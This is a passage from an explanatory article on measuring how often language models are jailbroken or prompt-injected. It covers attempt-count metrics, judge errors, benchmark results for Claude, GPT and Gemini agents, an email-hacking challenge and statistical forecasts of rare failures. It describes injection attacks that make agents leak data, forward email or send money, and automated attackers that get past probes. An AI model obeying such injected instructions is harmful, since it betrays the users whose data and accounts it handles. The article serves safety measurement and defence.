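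Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations per request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000, for two Qwen models. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution, fitted to the same range, was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other. With other judges, a simple power law was off by a factor of up to 20. These errors are in the unbroken share, which is very small at large N, so the corresponding errors in ASR@N can be tiny.

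Biroli attributes the exponential stage to the limited number of requests. Once the attack has broken nearly all the requests in a list of 400, the hardest one alone determines the curve, and the chance that a single request survives falls exponentially. A longer list would usually contain harder requests, so the exponential stage would start later. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the list, and the stage started later in larger subsets. A true floor under p would remain however many requests the list contained.

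This is good evidence about Biroli's own data but weaker evidence about the results of Halder and colleagues. Biroli says the model doesn't describe GCG and similar attacks, which search for a prompt step by step. A stronger attack also raises p for the hardest request on a list, so the exponential stage would begin sooner even without a floor. Both explanations therefore fit Halder and colleagues' results. Repeating their GCG experiments with lists of different lengths would help decide between the two explanations.

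### Attempts that only look different

All these curves assume that each attempt gives the attacker a new chance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that some of their own attempts did not. For an attack that always used the same prompt, they had collected 100 answers per request with a fixed random seed and the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, set to zero. The 100 answers were therefore one attempt repeated, with small differences caused by how the server batched requests.

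The mistake was hard to see because every stored answer was a genuine response from the model. The researchers calculated ASR@N from these answers with a standard formula. If k of M stored attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) counts combinations, as in SmoothLLM's formula. This is correct for any set of stored answers. It describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ. Otherwise the test resembles entering the same padlock code 100 times, and it can make a model look much safer than it is.

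Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by N and taking the median over all requests. This median was between 0.97 and 1 in their corrected main experiments. A low median is a warning but doesn't always mean an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

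Biroli's two sets of attempts show a milder version of the problem. At first, extra answers to the same variation helped the attack about as much as new variations did, but they gradually became less useful. All the answers to one variation share that variation's advantage or disadvantage.

### Judges that make mistakes

An automated judge also has N chances to be wrong about each request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 39.5% chance of making at least one in 50 attempts, so a model that never produced a harmful answer would appear to have an ASR@50 of 39.5%. With 1,000 attempts, the figure would be practically 100%.

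In an experiment published in October 2026, they asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, without changing the wording, and compared three judges:

| How they judged the answers | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Searching for the absence of standard refusal phrases | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A Qwen3 model following written criteria | 50% |
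| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Searching for refusal phrases was the least reliable method because it counted any answer without such a phrase as a success. Some of those answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Repeated sampling probably still produced some real failures, because in a separate test with one attempt per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judges. However, 42% is a rough estimate from one person's reading, on a small and old model.

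Judge error may also affect the dispute about large N. If a judge wrongly flags harmless answers at a constant rate, every request has at least roughly that chance of an apparent success on each attempt. The measured curve then becomes exponential, as it would with a real floor under p. In Biroli's experiments, a judge called Granite flagged 4.4% of the answers, while HarmBench's own classifier flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with only 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. These figures suggest Granite wrongly flagged almost 4% of all answers. If those errors were independent, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still have about a 98% chance of an apparent success within 100 attempts.

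With Granite as the judge, the exponential stage on the smaller Qwen model began at about 100 attempts. With HarmBench's classifier, it had not begun by 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's model predicts that it would begin at about 20,000. Biroli's forecasts worked well with either judge, and when both had to agree that an attempt succeeded. The shape of the curve may therefore be more reliable than its height, but Granite's labels don't give the actual risk of harmful answers.

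Measuring ASR@N requires either a judge with a false-alarm rate well below 1/N or people to check every apparent success. Hughes and colleagues checked every one, which removed false successes but created a smaller error in the other direction. Their program sometimes stopped working on a request after a false alarm. When they corrected the label, the request counted as unbroken even though the program had not used all its attempts. They think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at large N.

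Asking the judge several times may also help. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated it successful ten times in a row. This lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, across four attacks including Best-of-N. The decline disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from randomness in the judge. They tested only ten harmful requests, so one changed result moved the rate by 10 points.

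The stricter rule can also reject real successes. A judge that correctly flags a harmful answer 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge consistent, but it may then repeat the same mistake every time.

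## Prompt injection tests that count the attacker's attempts

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, also reads text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and shared documents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in such text, hoping the agent will follow it as though it came from the user. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

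The user sees only the summary and may never learn that anyone tried. The number of attempts depends on how much outside text agents read, not on how many users are malicious. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since sending the same email to a thousand inboxes can produce a thousand attempts. The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. An agent that controls a browser can open URLs, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these abilities.

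### Gray Swan's two benchmarks

Anthropic reports attack success by number of attempts in its system cards, the test results it publishes with its models. Many of these tests come from Gray Swan, a security company. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic used Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Gray Swan collected attacks from an online arena where thousands of expert testers tried to break leading models, and kept those that also worked on models they hadn't originally targeted. The attacks tried to make an agent reveal confidential data, pursue a competing goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action, such as an unauthorised payment. ART includes both hidden attacks and jailbreaks and injections that the attacker sends directly to the model. Attacks succeeded more often on every model when Gray Swan added the direct attacks to the hidden ones.

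Gray Swan reports the same metric as ASR@N, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k = 1, 10 and 100.

By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped using ART. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which contains only hidden attacks. Gray Swan built IPI with several model developers, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who work at Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the two government bodies.

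The July version has 28 scenarios. In each, an agent has a realistic task, such as writing code or operating a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker wants it to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the competitors' attacks and selected 1,130 that worked well across models, or about 40 per scenario.

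Gray Swan selected for attacks that transfer between models, so these are harder to withstand than a random sample of injections from the internet. But the competitors wrote them before the test for other models, and nobody adapted them to the model under test. The result is an average-case rate over a difficult set of attacks, and a determined attacker could succeed more often.

Comparisons between companies are also uneven. Gray Swan tested Claude models without extra safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Models that contestants attacked directly usually do worse, because some of the attacks were written for them. For this reason, Anthropic says the July result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable.

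### Results from late 2025 to late 2026

*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in ART succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The software developer Simon Willison transcribed the chart from Anthropic's announcement, which also gives figures for two competitors. The numbers in brackets in the table are what the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, would predict if every scenario had the model's average p.

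| ART, late 2025 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (38%) | 63% (99%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% (74%) | 87.8% (practically 100%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% (74%) | 92% (practically 100%) |

In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 from a different kind of test, which allowed up to 200 attempts per scenario. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking (reasoning at length before it acts), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later tests of graphical interfaces used 14. If every attempt in every scenario had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded in all the scenarios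 within 200 attempts, but without safeguards they apparently failed in three.

Opus 5 followed in July, with the first results in the next table. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported on an enlarged IPI benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

| IPI benchmark | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, equal p |
|---|---|---|---|
| *July version* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
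| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| *September version* | | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. The best result from another company was 16.5% in July, for Muse Spark, and 9.2% in September, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

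ART and IPI use different scenarios and attacks, so Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten attempts can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 to conclude that the newer model is 17 times safer. Even the two versions of IPI differ a good deal. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September for the same model, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks and began testing with Anthropic's misuse filters on. Those filters pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8.

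Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The launch page, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions only the improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figures no longer describe Anthropic's newest model.

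### What the shortfall shows

Every result in the two tables is lower than the equal-p formula predicts. This is the same flattening that unequal probabilities caused in Best-of-N jailbreaking, and the size of the gap roughly indicates how much the probability of success varies between scenarios.

For Opus 4.5 the gap is small at ten attempts and large at 100. A very simple model reproduces this if 63% of the scenarios have a p of about 7.5% and the rest have a p of zero. The average is then 4.7%, and the success rate is 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, almost exactly as reported. The smoother Beta distribution fits less well. With the same average and the same success rate after 100 attempts, it predicts only about 28% after ten. The reported figures therefore suggest a fairly sharp division between scenarios that an attacker can break with some persistence and scenarios where attacks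 hardly ever succeed.

As with the HarmBench requests, these figures can't show that p is exactly zero for any scenario, because an attacker would almost always fail in all 100 attempts even if p were one in 10,000.

Counts by scenario give more direct evidence. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 with extended thinking on 14 graphical-interface scenarios, with 200 attempts at each and no extra safeguards. The attacks succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 times out of 2,800. If the chance of success per attempt were the same in every scenario, attacks would be expected to succeed at least once in about nine of the 14. But all the successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. The 0.54% average is much too low for that scenario and probably too high for the other 13.

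### Rounding at very low rates

The gap for Opus 5 on the July IPI benchmark is harder to interpret because Anthropic rounds its figures to one decimal place. A reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which puts the equal-p prediction for 15 attempts between 2.2% and 3.7%. The reported 2.0% could be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly half below that prediction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, rounding moves the prediction by only about half a percentage point either way, so rounding can't explain the gap between 38% and 20.0%.

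For Fable 5.1, the apparent shortfall against the formula's prediction comes entirely from rounding the per-attempt rate up to 0.1%. At that rate, the formula predicts 1.5% for 15 attempts, compared with the reported 1.0%. But Anthropic also reports the underlying counts, five successes in 7,124 runs, which give a rate of 0.07%. With this rate, the formula predicts 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for 15, and both match the reported results.

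This match can occur even when some scenarios are harder than others. If p is far below 1/k in every scenario, the chance of success within k attempts is close to kp in each one, so the average is close to k times the average p. The average falls short of that only if some scenarios have a p high enough for several of the k attempts to succeed, because several successes count the same as one. Fable 5.1's scenarios do differ. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the agent used other tools.

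With so few successes, chance also affects the measured rate more than rounding does. If the test were rerun at the same true rate, anywhere from one to ten successes in 7,124 runs would be unsurprising. A ranking of models that differ by 0.1 percentage points per attempt would not mean much.

### Coding, graphical interfaces and browsers

Anthropic also tests coding and graphical interfaces with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 graphical-interface scenarios. Gray Swan later found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had in fact used thinking, so the earlier cards' only reliable results for those models are the ones with thinking.

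Results can differ widely between surfaces, the kinds of environment an agent works in. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most of the graphical-interface scenarios. A company that uses agents only to write code could reasonably care more about the coding result and would learn little from an average over both surfaces.

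A zero on one surface was still measured against a particular attacker. In September, Anthropic reported on a stronger version of Shade for coding, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares it with the older version. Anthropic's misuse filters were again on and passed some requests to Opus 4.8.

| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
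|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, older attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker, with probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The probes inspect what the agent has read and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 91% to about a fifth of that, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The reduction makes little difference to an attacker with 200 attempts. For the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts to be only 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.005%.

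Much of the weakness in this test came from the fallback model. Coding requests that a filter flagged as possible cyberattacks were passed to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's test occurred on these requests, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filters probably also explain part of the change in Opus 5's result against the older attacker. In July, when the tests did not include the fallback, that attacker had broken only 13 scenarios. Users of a strong model may therefore face the risk of a weaker one when a filter reroutes their requests. The fallback made no visible difference on the IPI benchmark.

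Anthropic says the Shade tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a particular company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of being caught. These are fair reasons not to read 91% as a forecast, but they are weaker for widely sold products, because attackers can often buy the same product and practise on their own accounts before targeting a victim.

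The browser tests gave the best results. In July, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the environments. If every attempt had independently had a 3.70% chance of success, about 40 environments would have had at least one success. In the 11 that had one, more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

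With a set of safeguards called auto mode, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. Auto mode combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The tests don't measure the product's security with auto mode turned off, because the product would still run the probes, and Anthropic tested it only with all the safeguards or none. Even if all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%. Ten attempts in each environment are also weak evidence about an attacker who makes 200.

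For an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, with an attacker who had 100 attempts per environment. The 1.4% is the share of all the attacks the agent encountered that succeeded, not the share of environments the attacker broke within 100 attempts. If p were the same everywhere, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give the attacker a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The real figure is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the published rate.

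### Many users instead of many tries

Even a correct figure for k attempts measures only how often one attacker breaks one scenario in k tries. A developer with millions of users also needs to know the total number of successful attacks. That total depends on the average p and on the number of malicious texts that agents read, which no benchmark measures.

If agents running on one model read a million injected emails a day (a made-up figure) and p is 0.07%, Fable 5.1's rate on IPI, the developer should expect about 700 successful attacks a day. If the attackers all send the same email, the successes may cluster, with few on most days and thousands on a bad one. A person whose agent reads ten such emails a year would have less than a 1% chance of a successful attack that year.

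The estimate of 700 could be far too high, because most real injections are probably cruder than the benchmark's selected attacks, and products add safeguards that Gray Swan switched off. It could also be too low if attackers use something like the stronger version of Shade. The expected number of successes is the right measure for most of this harm, since each success typically hurts one user or company, but it is the wrong measure for an injection that lets an attacker into critical infrastructure.

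### Whether the problem is nearly solved

When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes a fuller version, in which he adds that the success rate "drops to ~0" with the model's own training, the probes and auto mode together. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* came close to the same conclusion, based on the 129 environments.

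According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic presented Opus 4.5's results to show progress, "not to claim the problem is solved", and expected determined attackers with enough time to do better. Willison put the figures under the heading "Still susceptible to prompt injection", because even the best model in the chart failed more than half the time when attackers had 100 attempts.

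Defences have improved since then, and someone who uses an agent with every safeguard on now has good reason to expect an ordinary injected web page to fail. The evidence for a rate near zero is much weaker. It rests on ten attempts per browser environment, and two months later the stronger coding attacker got past the probes in nearly every scenario. Anthropic did not include auto mode's second filter in those coding results, so they don't refute Cherny's claim about the full set of defences. But "~0" could mean very different numbers of successful attacks. For the million injected emails a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 successes a day, and a rate of one in a million would mean one. Telling these rates apart would take far more than 1,290 attempts.

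## Anthropic's forecasts of rare failures from small tests

A test in which every attack fails still puts an upper limit on p. Suppose a tester makes m independent attempts and none succeeds. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ᵐ, and the limit is the value of p that makes it 5%:

(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05, so m · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/m. This is the limit used earlier for tests without failures, which statisticians call the rule of three. If p were any higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would have no failures, and in that sense the tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/m. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million attempts without a successful jailbreak.

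A clean test of m attempts gives little assurance about a deployment of the same size. If p were 3/m, the next m attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To keep the chance of any success in n attempts below 1%, p must be below about 0.01/n. Showing that takes a clean test of about 300n attempts, which is 300 times the size of the deployment and more than any developer can run.

### Six thousand emails and no leak

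A public challenge in 2026 was a clean test of this kind. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and inviting people to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of instructions on protecting the file and ignoring commands in emails. In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) reported that by June the total had reached 6,000 emails and nobody had obtained the secrets.

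By the rule of three, p was below 0.05% for emails of that kind, if the attempts were independent. They probably weren't, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each of the 2,000 participants counts as a single attempt, the upper limit on p rises to 0.15%.

The setting also helped the assistant. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began to skip emails that resembled earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around email 500, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". An assistant with an ordinary inbox would see only an occasional attack among real messages and have less reason to be suspicious. Participants also got almost no feedback, because Fiu read its mail in batches every three hours and had instructions not to reply without approval, according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026). Most people therefore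 made one-shot attempts. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

The limit does not cover better attacks. In Anthropic's February tests of the same model, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. The results can both be right because the attacks and tasks differed. Willison took the challenge as a sign that training against injections is working, but still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

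### Bounds when some attempts succeed

If some attempts succeed, a tester can use a Clopper–Pearson interval, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934. Suppose x of m attempts succeed. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which x or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance:

the sum of C(m, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ over k from 0 to x = 0.025.

The lower end is the success probability at which x or more successes would have a 2.5% chance. For the five successful injections in 7,124 runs against Claude Fable 5.1, the interval is 0.02% to 0.16%. With no successes, the upper end is about 3.7/m, which is looser than the rule of three because half of the interval's 5% error is allotted to the lower end.

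Testing several versions of a system and releasing the best one weakens these guarantees, since each version is another chance for a bound to be wrong. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this for filters that consist of a model and a prompt. It divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidate prompts, so by the union bound the chance that any of their bounds is wrong stays within 5%. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, and a test with no failures in m trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6/m instead of 3/m.

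Sampling rarely gives a useful lower limit on a very small p, because that limit stays at zero until a failure appears in the sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit for a single fixed prompt that holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A search can find some of the harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower limit on p, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to it.

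The search uses patterns in the model's internal activity to choose the branches that look most harmful. If those patterns are a poor guide, the lower limit on p is less useful but still valid. When Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, was asked for bomb ingredients at a temperature of 1, a 1,000-token search showed that p was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens, enough for about 70 answers, gave a Clopper–Pearson interval from zero to 5%.

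Repeated samples from a fixed prompt are independent, so this lower limit is the kind of evidence a critic needs to argue that aggregate risk is high. Someone who sent the prompt 2.5 million times would have at least a 63% chance of getting an answer counted as harmful. But Nazeri and colleagues counted every answer that named one of three chemicals as harmful, including some that gave only general information. A lower limit also can't show that a model is safe.

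### Elicitation probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one sampled response shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. Two queries may both be refused every time in a test even though their elicitation probabilities are one in 10,000 and one in a trillion. Measuring these probabilities shows how close each query came to a failure.

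Suppose people send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities. For someone searching for a jailbreak, it measures how well the best of n queries works.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%. It counts queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
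- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The ASR@N forecasts described earlier extrapolate to more attempts at a fixed list of requests. Here, the number of different queries grows, and each new query may be riskier than any in the test.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

The forecast depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues assume that this tail becomes a straight line on a suitable scale, and they extend that line to make the forecast.

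1. Measure p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so any score on the extended line converts back to a probability below 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores. The i-th highest of m scores marks roughly the top i/(m + 1) of all queries.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores.
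4. To forecast the highest score among n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this step with the wrong sign before b.)
5. Convert back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls exponentially, so the logarithm of the share of values above a high score is close to a straight line when plotted against that score. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel by analogy with how models improve during training, but they haven't proved that it applies.

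Suppose, for example, that the line passes through p = 10⁻⁶ at one query in 100 and p = 10⁻⁵ at one query in 1,000. A straight line on this scale means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by the same factor, here 5/6, so the exponent goes from −6 to −5, then to about −4.2 and −3.5.

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest p |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.007% |
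| 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 0.13% |
| 10 million | 0.4% |
| 1 billion | 2% |

Aggregate risk also depends on the less risky queries. Jones and colleagues estimate it by drawing n probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the fitted line for the rarest ones. They find that many queries, each very unlikely to cause a failure, can produce a high aggregate risk.

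If the line in this example held for all queries, not only the riskiest, the average p would be about 9 × 10⁻⁸. Across ten million queries, the chance of at least one failure would be about 60%, even though the worst query would be expected to work only once in about 260 tries. Blocking every query with a p above one in 1,000 would prevent only about 3% of the expected failures, because most would come from the far more numerous queries with smaller probabilities. A developer who looks only for prompts that reliably break the model would miss nearly all of this risk.

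### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out a key fact about making or handling it. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the answer. They then measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or the corresponding base models (the versions before safety training) would produce a specific sentence containing the fact. They could compute this probability exactly with a single pass through the model, without repeated sampling.

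They forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, and the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. The baseline depends mostly on typical queries, while the straight-line forecast uses only the ten riskiest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

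| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

To forecast behaviour frequency, Anthropic's researchers used the probability of a keyword instead of the whole sentence, because whole sentences are rarely probable enough to cross a threshold.

The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal forecasts hardly improved.

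Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the straight-line method tended to overestimate the risk.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of how often a model gives useful help, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. This test is more realistic, but the probabilities were larger and the extrapolation was shorter.

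The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to cause. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

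No experiment extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion a day would require more than six, and small errors in the line grow the further it is extended. In the made-up example, if the riskiest query in 1,000 had a p of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for a billion queries would be about 15% instead of 2%. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not study adaptive attackers or users who start doing new things with a model.

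### Rare kinds of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' prompts from toxic conversations in the public WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The method did much worse than in the original experiments, although the behaviour was mild and all the models were open.

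Their analysis explains how the method can err in both directions. With only ten points, random variation makes the fitted line predict too high on average, which may be why the original forecasts leaned towards caution. Forecasts can still be too low if the tail curves upwards instead of following a straight line, or if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed.

Their password experiment shows what happens when a small test misses rare, strong prompts. They told a small model never to reveal a password, then tried to extract it with ordinary jailbreak templates and a few much stronger prompts built with GCG. The strong prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line describes the ordinary prompts well but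 not the strong ones, which are the ones that matter. Drawing the line in a better way wouldn't help, because the test contains no information about the strong prompts. The original experiments largely avoided this problem because one model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instructions.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found a similar bias when extrapolating from small errors to severe ones. It used a law from seismology that relates the number of large earthquakes to the number of small ones. Across 21 open models, the predicted and actual numbers of catastrophic errors were moderately correlated, but the predictions were too low for 17 models and too high for none.

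OpenAI has tried to make the test prompts more representative. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on realistic conversations before release, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. But the rule of three limits what counting failures directly can show, because even if a million simulated conversations contain no failure, the rate could still be three in a million.

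### Measuring very small probabilities

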